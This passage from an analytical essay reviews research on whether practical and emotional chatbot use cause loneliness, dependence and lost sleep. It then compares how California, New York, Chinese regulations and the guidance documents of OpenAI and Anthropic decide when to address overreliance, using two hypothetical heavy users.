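Another reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported much less AI use than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference, which suggests that this risk is real.

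About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the control group also failed to complete the final survey, and the researchers had to correct for this difference statistically. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who would find it hardest to stop. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, and estimates of much smaller effects from such a sample can easily be too large. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no say in the design or the results.

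Even with these weaknesses, the experiment is a reason not to assume that practical use is harmless. It doesn't show that practical use is compulsive, and a person can lose some contact with others without having trouble stopping their use of the app.

### Emotional conversations in randomised trials

People who talk to AI about their feelings may have been lonelier to begin with. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning conversation topics at random.

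*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received a non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and a third could talk about anything.

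People with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and showed slightly less problematic use. These differences disappeared among people who talked for longer each day. Emotional dependence rose more steeply with daily time among people with non-personal topics than among those who chose their own. These results for dependence are the opposite of what we would expect if personal conversations caused dependence and factual ones were safe.

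The results for time spent with the chatbot were more consistent. Whatever the topic, people who spent longer with it were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign the amount of time, so lonely people may have chosen to spend longer. The study also had no group without AI. On average, participants became less lonely and less sociable over the four weeks, but a change of season could explain that just as well as the chatbot could.

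The trial provides little evidence about people in serious trouble. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and after the first week their average score for problematic use was 1.2, close to the minimum of 1. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), states that 2,539 people joined, so about 61% never finished.

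A larger trial found clearer effects of topic. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied both the topic, which was either emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates, and the model's manner. They altered the model's internal activity directly to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.

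After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with an AI had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, people who discussed emotional topics were no worse off, and people who discussed politics had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm, although they hadn't randomly assigned people to the groups in that comparison.

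Emotional topics had a bigger effect on reliance, raising it by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the gap grew from week to week. However, the measure covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. It is easier to act on advice about a quarrel with a sister than on advice about national pension policy, so some of the gap may only reflect that personal conversations are about things people can use.

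The most worrying finding is that about 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible early sign of dependency. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics led to one additional case for every 23 people. Emotional conversations with a warm model led to one additional case for every 11 people, compared with political conversations with a cold model. This is good evidence that the topic and the model's manner can affect attachment, but the pattern comes from trends in weekly and daily ratings, which don't show that anyone lost sleep or missed work.

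Neither trial compared emotional use with anything like Karin's coding. Debating public policy for ten minutes is non-emotional, but it doesn't produce anything a person might stay up until 3 a.m. to finish.

### The topic or the assistant's manner

Any harm from emotional conversations might come from how the assistant responds. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by varying the assistant's responses while keeping the kind of topic the same. In their three-week experiment, 1,364 American adults either had no assigned AI or discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought, the neutral one laid out several perspectives, and the challenging one argued back.

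People who used the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (an average rating of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood effortlessly by an AI makes friends seem like harder work.

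The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so the effect could be smaller in everyday use. Still, a trigger based on type of use would have classed everyone in the three AI groups as an emotional user and treated them all alike, even though the difference between the groups was something the company controls. The shift toward asking the AI was also no stronger among people with weaker social ties, which is some evidence against the idea that only isolated users are at risk.

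An assistant's manner doesn't fully explain harm either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models made people sadder to end their conversations, but had no measurable effect on emotional health or social connection after a month.

### Companionship and loneliness over a year

Short trials with assigned topics can't reproduce a relationship that someone has chosen and kept up for a year. To study such relationships, researchers have to observe people who already use companion apps, which again makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

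Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48), while people who used it more intensively reported higher well-being (+0.27). This is the strongest evidence here that the purpose of use matters more than the amount.

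More intensive use went with higher well-being among people who came mainly for reasons other than companionship. Among companionship users, the positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel (0.30 and −0.31), so intensive users felt about as good or bad as light ones. Having a large circle of close friends and relatives was also a strong predictor of well-being, with a coefficient of 0.49, compared with −0.22 for companionship in the same model. People with fewer close ties were more likely to seek companionship from the app, and a single survey can't show whether the app then made their lives better or worse.

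In a later study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year afterwards. Using the app for companionship at the start had no significant direct link to well-being at the end, but there was an indirect link. People who were more engaged with the app at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and those people spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. These indirect links were tiny, at −0.02 or −0.03. Because the researchers measured later use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to the app afterwards.

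Research on both work use and emotional use links AI use to changes in in-person contact. People who used AI mostly for practical tasks saw more people when they stopped using it, and Character.AI users who stayed heavily engaged saw fewer. If the harm is displacement of other people, an assistant could look for it directly by noticing that a user has stopped mentioning friends or keeps cancelling plans, whether the user spent the evening coding or talking about a breakup.

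Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them more didn't significantly reduce their connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The broader measure deserves more weight, and it suggests more clearly that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse.

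There is also evidence of benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness. This is compatible with the worse long-term results, because a conversation can make someone feel better for a while without giving them lasting companionship. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks and left no lasting improvement. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research with similarly mixed results.

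An average effect close to zero could also hide serious harm to a few people. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional use. They focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed most of the signs of emotional use, but a few showed them in over half of their conversations. In the MIT trial, increases in dependence and problematic use were concentrated among the participants who spent the most time with the chatbot. Averages could hide such harm in work use too, but nobody has published a comparable analysis of the heaviest users' well-being.

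### Software engineers who can't cut down

De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 119 software engineers about their use of language models. On most of the ten multiple-choice questions about addiction-related behaviour, more than half of the engineers chose "Often" or "Very Often". Many said they frequently spent longer with a model than they had intended, planned to rely on it less but failed, or felt restless without it. These answers are much less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that engineers depend on language models to save time, and often consult them before documentation or colleagues, but show few signs of compulsive use.

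The researchers reached their milder conclusion because engineers hardly mentioned loss of control in their written comments. When asked to imagine arriving at work without their AI tools, 45 engineers expected to work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 expected little or no effect. Only a few expressed annoyance or other feelings.

That question was a poor way to detect compulsive use. Karin could truthfully answer that she would use a search engine and finish a bit later, without revealing anything about how she spends her nights. The only other open question asked for an example of using a language model on a programming task. Neither question covered sleep, relationships or attempts to cut down, so the lack of comments about them is only weak evidence that respondents had no problems in these areas.

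The multiple-choice answers are hard to interpret too. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and didn't test statistically whether the questions measure addiction. Answers were similar across all ten questions, so some people may have answered from a general impression that they use AI a lot. De Souza Santos and colleagues also say they weren't trying to estimate how common these behaviours are, so their survey can't show that most engineers use AI compulsively or that compulsive use is rare.

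It does hint at the displacement that Zhao and colleagues describe. A clear majority of the engineers reported often relying on a language model instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings. But only a minority would put AI-written code into production without human review. An engineer can therefore check everything the model writes and still stop talking to coworkers.

First-hand accounts describe loss of control in work use. In *Agent Psychosis* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher recalls two months of excessive prompting after discovering Claude as a coding agent, a system that writes and tests software with little supervision. Ronacher barely slept and built many tools that went mostly unused. The essay also describes watching someone at 3 a.m. run a tenth parallel coding session and claim never to have been more productive. "I don't see productivity," Ronacher writes, and suggests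 that such a person may need to step away from the machine.

LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) describes similar cases. Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at the advertising company WPP, codes later into the night without being told to and has trouble getting up from the computer. Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, had a normal social life until some time in 2025, but now starts each weekend with a plan for side projects and finds that the weekend is gone. Both enjoy the work. Sims, at least, would probably meet the criterion of behavioural salience, because coding has crowded out other activities.

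These accounts can't show how many developers lose sleep, because a journalist looking for such developers will find some. The accounts are also mixed. Another developer in the article goes to bed later because of coding projects but also takes more walks, since agents do the typing. Sims expects the problem to fade as the novelty does. But the accounts show that someone can lose sleep and weekends to an assistant without using it for comfort or feeling attached to it.

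In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) offers an explanation for the pull of vibe coding, which means having AI produce large amounts of code, often without reading it. Some slot machines play celebratory sounds when a player bets 20 cents and gets 15 back, so that a loss feels like a win. Thomas argues that a screen full of new code can have the same effect, because the programmer may not learn for weeks whether any of it is useful. This is an analogy without experimental evidence, but it fits Ronacher's pile of unused tools. It also weakens the argument that work has outside checks, because those checks may come too late for Karin to realize at midnight that she isn't making progress.

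### Longer hours and lost skills

Workplace data show longer hours, though the extra work isn't necessarily compulsive. LeadDev reports that the analytics firm Multitudes tracked more than 500 developers and found a 19.6% rise in commits (code submissions) outside usual hours among those using AI. Another firm, ActivTrak, analysed data on 163,638 employees from 2023 to 2025 and linked AI to a 46% increase in productive hours on Saturdays and a 58% increase on Sundays.

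Late-night code commits are a poor measure of how much rest people lose to work. An agent may have finished the job while its user slept, or the user may have taken the afternoon off. Percentage increases in weekend work can also sound large when people did little of it before. Since the firms didn't assign AI at random, ambitious employees or demanding managers may explain part of the rise.

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, observed how AI that saves time on each task can lead to more work overall at an American technology company. Workers used AI during lunch and in short gaps between tasks, and gave their agents one more job just before leaving their desks. They also took on new kinds of work because AI made it seem possible. Their days had fewer pauses, and the researchers warn of overload and burnout once the excitement wears off. The findings are preliminary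 and come from a single company.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, going without AI for two weeks didn't measurably change how long people worked. But their participants were ordinary ChatGPT users, while the field study followed people at a technology company. AI may lengthen the working day for enthusiastic developers but not for someone who asks it to polish a few emails. Long hours also aren't the same as overreliance. If Karin's manager demands the extra work, advice to take a break from the assistant would not address the cause.

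People can also lose skills, even when they sleep well. Celebi told LeadDev that when Claude uses an unfamiliar software library, he can no longer debug his own code and has to keep asking the AI for answers. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, worked with a team in which nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of their system fitted together. She calls this "cognitive debt". De Souza Santos and colleagues also cite education research linking extensive dependence on language models to poorer comprehension and a weaker sense of owning the finished work.

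Anecdotes like these don't show whether someone forgot a skill or never needed it. Celebi would also have struggled with an unfamiliar library before AI, though he might have learned the library before using it. People may also be poor judges of the problem. Thomas cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is a reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well work with AI is going.

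### Comparing the harms

The table sets the most informative evidence on each kind of harm side by side.

| Harm | Work use or mostly practical use | Emotional use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Zhao and colleagues: 0.10 standard deviations lower after stopping all AI use (randomised) | Fang and colleagues: 0.03 points higher with personal topics than with free choice, on a scale from 1 to 4 (randomised) |
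| Emotional health | Zhao and colleagues: no clear change after stopping (randomised) | Kirk and colleagues: 0.06 standard deviations worse than with political topics (randomised) |
| Dependence or loss of control | De Souza Santos and colleagues: most engineers often reported several signs, but hardly mentioned them in comments (unvalidated survey) | Kirk and colleagues: one extra person in 23 came to want the AI more while liking it less (randomised) |
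| Lost sleep and longer hours | LeadDev: personal accounts, and 19.6% more out-of-hours commits (observational) | Clinical and personal accounts |
| Lost skills | LeadDev: personal accounts | Not measured in these studies |

The evidence is better for emotional use, but that doesn't mean the harm is greater. Researchers have run several trials of personal conversations, but none that assigned people to weeks of intensive coding. The average effects in existing trials are small for both types of use. Comparing 0.10 with 0.06 doesn't show which use is more harmful, because one experiment compared AI with no AI and the other compared two kinds of conversation. For lost sleep and missed obligations, the harms that Karin and Owen share, the evidence for both types of use is limited to individual cases and indirect measures.

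None of these studies used a separate measure of harm, such as sleep, to test whether the type of use predicts harm better than signs of lost control do. The trial by Fang and colleagues comes closest. They measured problematic use, which includes excessive and compulsive use, after the first week and again at the end. A participant whose first score was one standard deviation (0.35 points) above average would typically have finished about 0.25 points higher than an average participant. Being assigned personal topics made a difference of only 0.03 points, toward less problematic use.

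This comparison makes the early signs look more predictive than they are, because people tend to give similar answers to the same questionnaire three weeks apart. Another result from the trial doesn't have this weakness. Among people who already had high scores for problematic use, non-personal topics led to more problematic use by the end, and personal topics led to less. An assistant that monitored only emotional conversations would have missed the group that ended with more problematic use.

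The strongest evidence that type of use predicts low well-being comes from the Character.AI survey, where companionship users reported clearly lower well-being. Asking for companionship could identify people who are struggling even if companionship does no harm. But those results come from an app designed for talking to characters, and the link to later well-being mostly disappeared in the year-long follow-up. They are weak evidence about Owen, who is using a general assistant to get through a breakup.

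The trials also suggest a difference in risk far smaller than the tenfold one assumed in the earlier calculation. Emotional topics raised by 27% the odds of the pattern that worried Kirk and colleagues. People who seek out emotional support may be at higher risk than people assigned to talk about their feelings, so the real difference could be larger, but it would have to be far larger to justify ignoring work use. Signs of lost control probably predict harm better than the type of use does, although there is little direct evidence for this. To test it, researchers could record what people use an assistant for and whether they have tried and failed to cut down, then see which better predicts how they are sleeping six months later.

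## What laws and company rules take as the trigger

If signs of lost control predict harm better than the type of use does, rules about overreliance should be based on those signs, but few are. California, New York and China each first define which products are companions, and then mostly go by hours of use. OpenAI and Anthropic do look for harm, but their examples of unhealthy reliance mostly involve emotional use.

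To compare the time limits, suppose two adults, Karin and Owen, use the same general assistant without stopping from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m.

### California and the word "only"

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. It gives operators of companion chatbots some duties toward all users, such as having a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, through a notification, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

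This trigger depends on time, not signs of harm, so a teenager who has skipped school all week to talk to a chatbot gets the same reminder as one chatting on a rainy Sunday. Adults get no break reminder, so the law doesn't address Karin's nights or Owen's.

The reminder applies only to companion chatbots, which the law defines by what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them for company. A companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude seem to fit this definition, since some people already get emotional support from them.

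The law then excludes a bot that is "used only for" certain purposes, including customer service, productivity and technical assistance. Because of the word "only", a small share of emotional conversations is enough to keep a general assistant from being excluded, even if nearly all of its conversations are about tasks, as the company figures indicate. The law therefore applies to the assistant even when someone uses it to write code. If Karin and Owen were both 16 and the operator knew it, both would get a reminder at 1 a.m.

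The word "only" therefore makes the law more even-handed than its list of exclusions suggests. But if Karin, the 16-year-old, switched to a program that does nothing but write code, the reminders could stop, even though she would be losing just as much sleep. The type of use still matters, but it depends on which product she chooses rather than what she types.

A company might argue for a narrower reading, in which the assistant is "used only for" technical assistance whenever a particular user does nothing else with it. This reading is less natural because the exclusion describes a bot, not a user's purpose. It would also bring back the unequal treatment that "only" seems to prevent, and it would be hard to apply to someone like Karin, whose coding sessions sometimes turn personal.

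The law also leaves open what counts as a continuing interaction. Karin may give a coding agent a job and wait forty minutes for the result. If each wait ends the interaction, she could work all night without reaching three hours. The reminder also depends only on hours of use, so a teenager who chats from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. doesn't get one, while a teenager who chats from noon to 4 p.m. does.

Under SB 243, operators have these duties only toward users they know to be minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. The law doesn't specify whether such an estimate counts as knowledge.

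From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports won't cover break reminders or excessive use, so the state can't use them to judge whether three hours was a sensible limit.

### New York's test of design and marketing

New York's law came into force earlier, on 5 November 2025, and applies to adults as well as minors. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the law joins these with "and", a system must do all three to qualify, so a general assistant can more easily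 fall outside it.

An assistant with a memory does the first, and Owen's conversations would probably satisfy the third. The second is less clear, because assistants mostly respond to what people ask, but a wellbeing check can count. If the assistant interrupts a debugging session to ask Karin how she is coping, it moves closer to the legal definition of a companion. Its maker could still reply that it never designed the assistant to simulate a relationship. The law also requires little of companions, only a protocol for suicidal users and a regular notice. Still, it is odd that asking about someone's wellbeing counts toward the definition.

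New York's exclusion for work tools is also looser than California's. It covers any system "primarily designed and marketed" to provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, whereas California's exclusion depends on every use of the bot. A company that sells its assistant mainly as a tool therefore has a good case for exclusion in New York, even if thousands of people confide in it. Owen would then get no notice, although he would get one for the same conversation in a companion app.

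Karin could fall outside the law for other reasons too. It protects people who use a companion "for personal use" and excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, so it probably doesn't apply to her if her employer provides the assistant. If the software is a hobby and the assistant counts as a companion, she gets the same notices as Owen.

An operator must notify users that they aren't communicating with a human when they start and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice is required at most once a day. Karin and Owen would see the notice at 10 p.m. and again at 1 a.m. It doesn't have to mention rest or how long they have been using the assistant, so it isn't a break prompt in the usual sense.

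The governor nevertheless presented the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", the heading it appears under in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state lawmaker Alex Bores instead explained that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know better, and that a reminder interrupts the growth of emotional attachment. The content of the notice fits his explanation better, because Karin, who has no feelings about the assistant, would learn nothing from it.

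### China's two-hour reminder and its test for dependence

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services include both a time trigger and an evidence-of-harm trigger. Five government agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

Article 18 contains both triggers. When a provider finds that a user is showing signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them prominently, for instance in a pop-up window, that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind every user, after every two hours of continuous use, to pay attention to how long they have been using the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties that arise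 once a user shows signs of dependence, but in the full text it is a separate duty. If the service is covered, Karin and Owen would each get reminders at about midnight and 2 a.m.

Article 8 of the Measures forbids providers to induce emotional dependence or addiction by pandering to users in ways that damage their real relationships. Article 18 is broader and refers to excessive dependence in general. Two failed attempts to cut down ought to count as a sign of excessive dependence, whether the person was using the assistant to code or to talk about a breakup. However, the Measures don't define excessive dependence or list its signs, so each provider has to choose its own test.

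The required message also doesn't fit the problem well, because someone who can't stop using an assistant probably knows that it is an AI. Article 10 goes somewhat further by requiring providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence. It also bars providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

The Measures require stronger evidence and a stronger response for emergencies. Under Article 13, a provider that finds a user in extreme emotional distress must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Matching the response to the evidence also makes sense for overreliance.

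These rules apply only to services that simulate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes customer service, knowledge Q&A, work assistants, study services and scientific research, but only if they don't involve such interaction. A work assistant that does involve it is therefore not exempt.

The Measures are less clear about a general assistant that helps Karin with code and Owen with his breakup. If the whole assistant counts as one service, both people are covered, much as in California. If a provider may separate the emotional functions from the rest, only Owen is covered. Article 22 slightly favours the second reading. It requires a safety assessment when a provider adds functions related to anthropomorphic interaction, which suggests that such functions can be part of a larger product. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the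 definitions still need work and recommend combining a general definition with a list of examples. They also criticise the Measures' standard for identifying vulnerable people as too simple, and would add a person's mental state. The special protections now go to minors and the elderly, so this change would bring the rules closer to evidence of harm.

The draft published on 27 December 2025 had a wider scope than the final version. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, quote its definition, which covered services that simulate human traits and engage in "emotional interaction" with people, without the word "sustained". They note that "emotional interaction" might need further clarification. Mayer Brown (2026) said the category included AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. Under the draft, a few consoling replies might have brought a general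 assistant within the rules, whereas the final version requires sustained interaction. The time reminder also seems milder in the final version. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* reports that the draft called for prompts to take a break after two hours, but the final text requires only a reminder about the time.

The official aims don't explain why the scope became narrower. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists healthy development, regulated use, national security, the public interest and people's legal rights, all of which would fit either version. The most likely explanation is that the agencies wanted to restrict one risk without burdening the rest of the industry. Article 3 sets out a tolerant and cautious approach that varies by type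 of service. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, identify the core risk in the Measures as a machine using human-like qualities to influence people. Given that risk, it is reasonable to leave out a tool that only fixes spreadsheets. If so, the agencies were dealing with a different problem, and the exclusion doesn't show that they found work use harmless.

### OpenAI's test for harm within emotional use

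OpenAI comes closer to using evidence of harm as the trigger, but only for harm that comes with attachment to the model. In October 2025 it described an internal guide to emotional reliance, whose example of a worrying pattern is "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships with people, wellbeing or obligations.

Because the definition requires damage, it doesn't flag people who are doing well, such as a widower who chats with an AI every evening but still sees his children, or someone who cries to ChatGPT once after a bad day. This makes it much better than a rule that flags everyone who talks about their feelings.

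The requirement of attachment excludes Karin, and it may even exclude Owen. If he goes over the breakup every night because he can't stop thinking about his ex, he may not be particularly attached to ChatGPT, and he may still see his friends. He would be using it compulsively to talk about an emotional subject, but without the exclusive attachment that OpenAI describes.

The definition therefore misses people harmed by work use, as did the earlier rule that tested only emotional users. OpenAI offers exclusive attachment as an example, so its full guide may cover more. But the category is still called emotional reliance, and the post's other two categories are one for severe mental health symptoms and one for self-harm and suicide. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models but did not announce a similar test for people who can't stop working.

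On the same day, OpenAI (2025) published a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A new section called "Respect real-world ties" requires the assistant to support people's connection to the wider world, even if they see the assistant as a companion. The assistant may not engage in a relationship that undermines a person's ability or wish to have meaningful relationships with other people. The section has "root" authority, which means neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off.

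The examples show how the test for harm works. In one, a user who may be developing romantic feelings for the assistant asks whether that is okay. The approved answer is that it is, provided the feelings don't affect the user's real relationships or make them withdraw from what matters in life. The answer depends on the effects of the feelings, even though the topic is emotional. In another example, a user feels like giving up on all their friends, and the assistant gently suggests talking to them or to someone else.

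According to one sentence in the section, the assistant should help people find their own way and build tools, and shouldn't make decisions for them. This could also apply to work, for instance to a programmer who can no longer debug without AI, but the example that follows is about whether to break up with a boyfriend.

Lost sleep appears elsewhere in the Spec as a possible sign of mania. In one example, a user who feels incredible after two sleepless nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The approved response suggests rest and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. This example would be a good guide if Karin made similarly grand claims after two sleepless nights, but it is little help if she says she is tired and asks for the next function.

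The Spec's section on fairness may offer a better argument for treating Karin and Owen alike. It requires the assistant to ignore irrelevant details and apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In its example, the assistant must give the same score to two students, Maria and Mike, who submit the same proof. OpenAI wrote the section mainly with discrimination in mind, and someone could object that the topic of a conversation is relevant in a way that a student's name is not. But if two people show the same signs of harm, anyone making that objection needs evidence that the topic makes a difference.

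Later updates don't seem to have changed this. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 version added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 version clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers, and none of its other listed changes concerns reliance.

The Spec also has a commitment covering every type of use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises it as an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Karin's fifth hour of coding could be that kind of time. However, this is a promise about how the company designs its models, and it doesn't specify when an assistant should speak up. The Spec also describes only the model, so it leaves out product features such as ChatGPT's break reminder, which is the measure most likely to reach Karin.

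### Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse

Anthropic's general test is the most even-handed of these rules, but its examples are less so. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It says Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

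This test doesn't depend on the type of use. Karin and Owen have each tried twice to cut down, which is strong evidence that they don't endorse their present habits, so under this test Claude has reason to be concerned about both of them. The test gives it no reason to be concerned about someone who happily has Claude write all their code, or about the widower who would describe his evening chats as a pleasure.

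Askell and colleagues illustrate the test with two cases. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and that reliance is fine unless they have expressed a wish to improve. Someone who relies on Claude for emotional support can have that support, but Claude should also show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support, which is a mild reliance warning that the person asking for code doesn't get.

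This difference may not follow from the test, because the two cases differ in more than the type of use. The first is about losing a skill, and the second is about losing contact with people. A closer comparison would be a programmer who used to ask her colleagues for help and now asks only Claude. She might well regret that on reflection, and Claude could reasonably show that it cares about her having colleagues to turn to. Someone with plenty of friends who tells Claude about a bad day may want only a kind reply, just as the first programmer wanted only code. Applied to these two people, the test would reverse the pattern in the examples.

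The difference therefore requires the extra assumption that people who turn to AI for comfort are more likely to regret it than people who turn to it for code. That may be true, but the experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues justify treating the type of use as a weak prior at most.

The wording makes matters worse, because the emotional support case begins with "For example" and directly follows a sentence about situations in which Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest. Taken literally, the passage treats relying on Claude for emotional support as an example of harmful dependence. A more charitable reading is that the case only illustrates how to help someone without becoming their sole source of help.

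Another passage supports the charitable reading, because in it Askell and colleagues reject a rule triggered by the type of use alone. They warn against training Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest, because Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person.

The constitution also mentions wellbeing in a work request. If a user will lose their job unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, so a wellbeing check can be appropriate during a coding task. But this example is about pressure from a boss, not overreliance on Claude. The constitution comes closest to discussing compulsive use when it compares Claude to a trusted friend, whom we go back to because the friendship is good for us and not because we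 "feel a compulsion". The comparison applies to Karin as much as to Owen, but Askell and colleagues don't develop it into an example.

The first of the test's two weaknesses is that Claude usually can't know what someone would endorse on reflection. At 3 a.m., with the program finally running, Karin might call it the best night of her year, then wish on Monday that she had gone to bed. Failed attempts to cut down are useful evidence because they show what she wanted when she did reflect. Without such evidence, Claude has to guess, and its guess can depend on the type of use, since it is easy to imagine a lonely person regretting a night with a chatbot and a programmer being proud of one.

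The second weakness is that people can endorse things that harm them. After careful thought, Karin might decide that launching her product is worth a month of bad sleep. A test based on functional impairment would still flag her, but Anthropic's test probably would not. The two tests differ on paternalism, and the constitution mostly favors the user's choice, since it lists respect for people's decisions about their own lives alongside concern for their wellbeing. Claude could mention the lost sleep once, but it would have little reason to insist. The same must then hold for Owen if he decides that a month of late-night conversations is the best way to get over his ex.

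Businesses that build products on Claude can also restrict what it discusses. For example, Askell and colleagues say Claude should generally follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. A company could use such an instruction to keep a coding product within California's "only" exclusion. The assistant would then avoid talking about users' feelings and would not be required to remind teenagers to take a break.

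### How each rule would treat Karin and Owen

The table assumes that each law applies where Karin and Owen live and that the provider can detect the signs they show.

| Rule | Trigger | Users covered | Karin | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Time: every three hours on a companion chatbot | Known minors | Nothing; at 16, a break reminder at 1 a.m. | Nothing; at 16, a break reminder at 1 a.m. |
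| New York, Article 47 | Time: at the start and every three hours on an AI companion | Anyone using it for personal purposes | Nothing if the assistant is mainly a work tool; otherwise "not a human" notices, if her project is personal | Nothing if the assistant is mainly a work tool; otherwise "not a human" notices |
| China, two-hour rule | Time: every two hours on a service with sustained emotional interaction | All users of the service | Reminders at about midnight and 2 a.m. if the whole assistant is covered; otherwise nothing | Reminders at about midnight and 2 a.m. |
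| China, dependence rule | Evidence of harm: signs of excessive dependence or addiction | All users of the service | A reminder that the content comes from an AI, if the whole assistant is covered | A reminder that the content comes from an AI |
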